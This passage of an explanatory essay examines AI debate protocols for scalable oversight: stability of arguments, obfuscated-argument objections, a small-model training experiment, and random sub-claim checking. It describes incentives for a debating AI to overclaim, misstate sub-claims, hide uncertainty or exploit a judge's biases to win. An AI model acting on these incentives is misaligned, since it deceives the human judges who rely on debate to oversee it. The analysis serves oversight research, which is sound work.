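Alice can often make an argument more stable by adding evidence. If a programmer writes a whole program as one giant function, a reviewer will assume it has bugs somewhere. If she supplies many tests, the reviewer can doubt any one of them and still think the program probably works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that stable arguments exist whenever each human judgment has enough independent pieces of supporting evidence and is decided by majority vote. But the protocol doesn't check whether the evidence is independent. If a developer relies on majority votes for stability and the pieces of evidence share an error, even the safety guarantee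 may fail.

### No answer for "I don't know"

Bob can win by stating his uncertainty, but Alice can't, because she has to open with yes or no. She can later say that Bob's probability is about right, but she earns nothing for that. Suppose both debaters are 70% confident in a claim, and Bob says so. Alice then earns an average of 0.7 × rᵈ⁺¹ for opening with yes and 0.3 × rᵈ⁺¹ for opening with no. She should say yes without any sign of doubt, just as a language model should guess on a test that gives no credit for "I don't know".

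A user who wants a probability could read Bob's number instead. That would give the 70% here if Bob has learned to estimate well in training and has the same evidence as Alice.

If Alice can't support her claim, she loses the reward for a true answer even when the claim is true. In the example with fifty steps, her average payoff is 0 when one step is false and 0.02 when all are true. A low payoff therefore doesn't show whether her claim was false or only *unsupported*, meaning she had no argument stable enough to withstand Bob's doubts.

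Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that stability is needed for usefulness but not for safety. If people read a rejection as "Alice hasn't shown this", they lose a true answer but don't accept a false one. But the opening answers are yes and no, so people could easily read a rejection of "yes" as "no". They would then accept a false answer when Alice was right but couldn't show it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Alice's average payoff to tell whether training has worked. If the payoff stays well below 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, she may lack the answers or stable arguments for them. Developers could learn from a low average that a whole set of questions is too hard, but not which correct claims Alice couldn't support.

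### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who described the problem of obfuscated arguments with Christiano in 2020, praised the technical work when discussing Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary. But she didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and she found the paper's title a bit misleading. She had always seen the problem as one of completeness. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is letting the honest ones through, and she said the protocol doesn't do this for her original examples.

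RSA-2048, a large number that nobody can factor, illustrates the problem. If a dishonest Alice claims that every range of possible factors is empty, Bob spreads his doubt over the ranges, and Alice can't gain by correcting him. But if an honest Alice defends the fast test that shows the number has factors, her proof also fails if a single step is wrong, so Bob can spread his doubt over the steps too. The protocol therefore blocks the false argument, but honest Alice also loses most of her reward.

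Barnes pointed out that debaters can quickly check a step in the proof but not a range of factors, and that the protocol makes no use of this difference between the two arguments. She hoped for a protocol that could detect the difference, which would make it possible to trust some long and delicate arguments. Even such a protocol would leave out anything a model knows but can't support with an argument people can understand.

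She also said that the 2025 definition of stability excluded every argument in which errors accumulate, including any proof that needs all its steps. The corrected definition admits such proofs, but the guaranteed reward for honesty can then be very small. If each of three rounds splits a claim into fifty necessary steps, the guaranteed reward is 1/50⁴, or about one six-millionth.

Irving agreed with her and wanted more experiments with human debaters and more datasets that test for obfuscated arguments, since he thought most later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, another alignment researcher, asked whether the result should still matter to people who hadn't realized that obfuscation threatens only completeness. He agreed that researchers need to find out how often stable arguments exist, and proposed testing debaters on whether a textbook uses theorem Y to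 prove theorem X. The debaters would see the textbook's proof but the judge would not. A dishonest debater could offer a different, valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau couldn't say what independent evidence of a proof's naturalness would look like.

These replies do not resolve the objection. The protocol removes the incentive to hide flaws, but nobody has measured how many true answers its stability condition would exclude.

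### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models as prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions, with larger models judging the final sub-claims. The estimator did not become reliably better calibrated. With 1-billion-parameter models, its accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly below zero. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the estimator gave every sub-claim a probability close to 50%, although it could read the passage, and the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

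Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way language models learn. Their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the weakness of the models, which they list as a limitation. The prover also barely changed during training, so the estimator never faced a skilled opponent. Guan and Hou trained the estimator with a proper scoring rule on the larger models' verdicts, not with the zero-sum payoff. The experiment shows that the estimator's job is hard for small models, but it provides little evidence about whether the payoff would make a capable estimator honest.

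### Checking sub-claims at random

Li and colleagues keep the idea of stability but drop Bob's probabilities. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. If her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, Bob can show this, and she loses. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, and she has to defend her answer to it in the same way. After d rounds, the judge checks the last sub-claim.

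The paper applies this to an AI system that has written a social science article and needs to show that a statistical assumption is justified. Everyone has agreed to accept the assumption if most of the relevant published articles are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 such articles, and Alice says that 66 of them, or two thirds, are correct and support the assumption. If the assumption fails the test, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of finding a false one, which is above the 1/4 that the paper gives for two thirds in general. He doesn't need to know which articles she has misrepresented.

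Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. A single false answer among the 50 would overturn the majority, and checking one of them at random would find it only 2% of the time. Bob points out that her argument is too sensitive to a single error, and she loses.

The same method works for rules other than a majority vote. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight, so that any set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights with the smallest possible sum, ρ. For the 66 papers, each weight is 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or just under 4. He then picks one sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, which gives him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. Computer scientists call ρ the *fractional block sensitivity*, and it is the same quantity as in the corrected definition of stability.

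If each of an argument's d rounds has a sensitivity of at most ρ, a false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that bound is 1/64 per debate. About 190 repetitions would then catch a false answer 95% of the time, whereas checking every end point of a three-round argument with 99 sub-claims per round would take about 970,000 judgments.

No other method could do much better without more information about how the judge decides. Li and colleagues prove that if every round has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the end points are all different questions, a checker that is wrong with probability at most δ needs at least (1 − 2δ) × ρᵈ human judgments. In the same example, 95% reliability requires at least 58 judgments. This holds even if Bob is honest and can see the whole argument from the start.

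The guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate. They apply to each question rather than on average, and Bob can follow the same procedure whatever Alice does. An honest Alice always wins if she can answer every sub-claim and her argument is stable enough. Bob never states a credence, so the protocol neither rewards nor punishes him for hedging.

Alice, however, can have a reason to overclaim. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption and the limit on ρ is 4. If she honestly says 50, she loses every time, although the assumption passes the agreed test. She has to name at least 66 papers to pass the sensitivity check. If she names 66, she makes false claims about 16 of them, but a single random check would miss these 76% of the time. She could also deny the assumption by saying that only 33 papers support it, and would win 74% of the time. Repeating the debate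 would expose both lies, but the honest answer would still lose. The completeness theorem does not cover this case because Alice has no honest argument that is stable enough.

If the judge rejects the last sub-claim, the judge has found one of Alice's answers wrong. If Alice loses for excessive sensitivity, her support was too narrow, but the claim may still be true. Developers could record the two kinds of loss separately, but a training reward that counts both as losses would treat a true but narrowly supported claim the same as a false one.

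### What the last judgment has to settle

Both protocols end with a person's ruling on a small claim, and they go wrong if that ruling is inaccurate. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, asked what would happen if judges always rated claims with a negative tone as improbable. Alice could exploit this bias because she writes the sub-claims. If Bob predicted the biased rulings, his numbers might contradict each other, and if he ignored the bias, the judge would contradict him. Irving answered that a systematic bias can produce a wrong result even if people judge every sub-claim, so the problem arises before any protocol chooses which ones to check.

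The small claims also have to settle the large one. For the two medieval texts, a judge can check whether they share a rare word, a source and a dialect. Suppose the debaters agree that at least two matches would mean one person wrote both texts. The texts share the word and the source but not the dialect, so the rule gives "same author".

Bob believes the evidence makes a single author 70% likely, and he reports that figure. In prover-estimator debate, with the same payoffs as for the three letters, Alice answers "same author" and says that his 70% is too low. She earns 0.325 in total, with 0.175 for her opening answer and 0.15 for the gap between his 70% and the 100% that the clues imply under the rule. If he had said 100%, she would have earned only 0.25. Bob loses by reporting his credence in the authorship because the protocol treats the agreed rule as the truth.

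Without such a rule, Alice cannot split her claim into subclaims. The theorems for prover-estimator debate cover only questions where the correct answer, whether yes or no, has an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. Neither answer about the two texts has such an argument.

Random checks have the same limit. If Alice lists 99 shared features and says 66 of them point to a single author, Bob can test whether she has described the features correctly. But two monks who learned to write from the same teacher could share all 99, and the best estimate might still be 70%. Bob's checks wouldn't reveal this, because every feature on Alice's list would be there.
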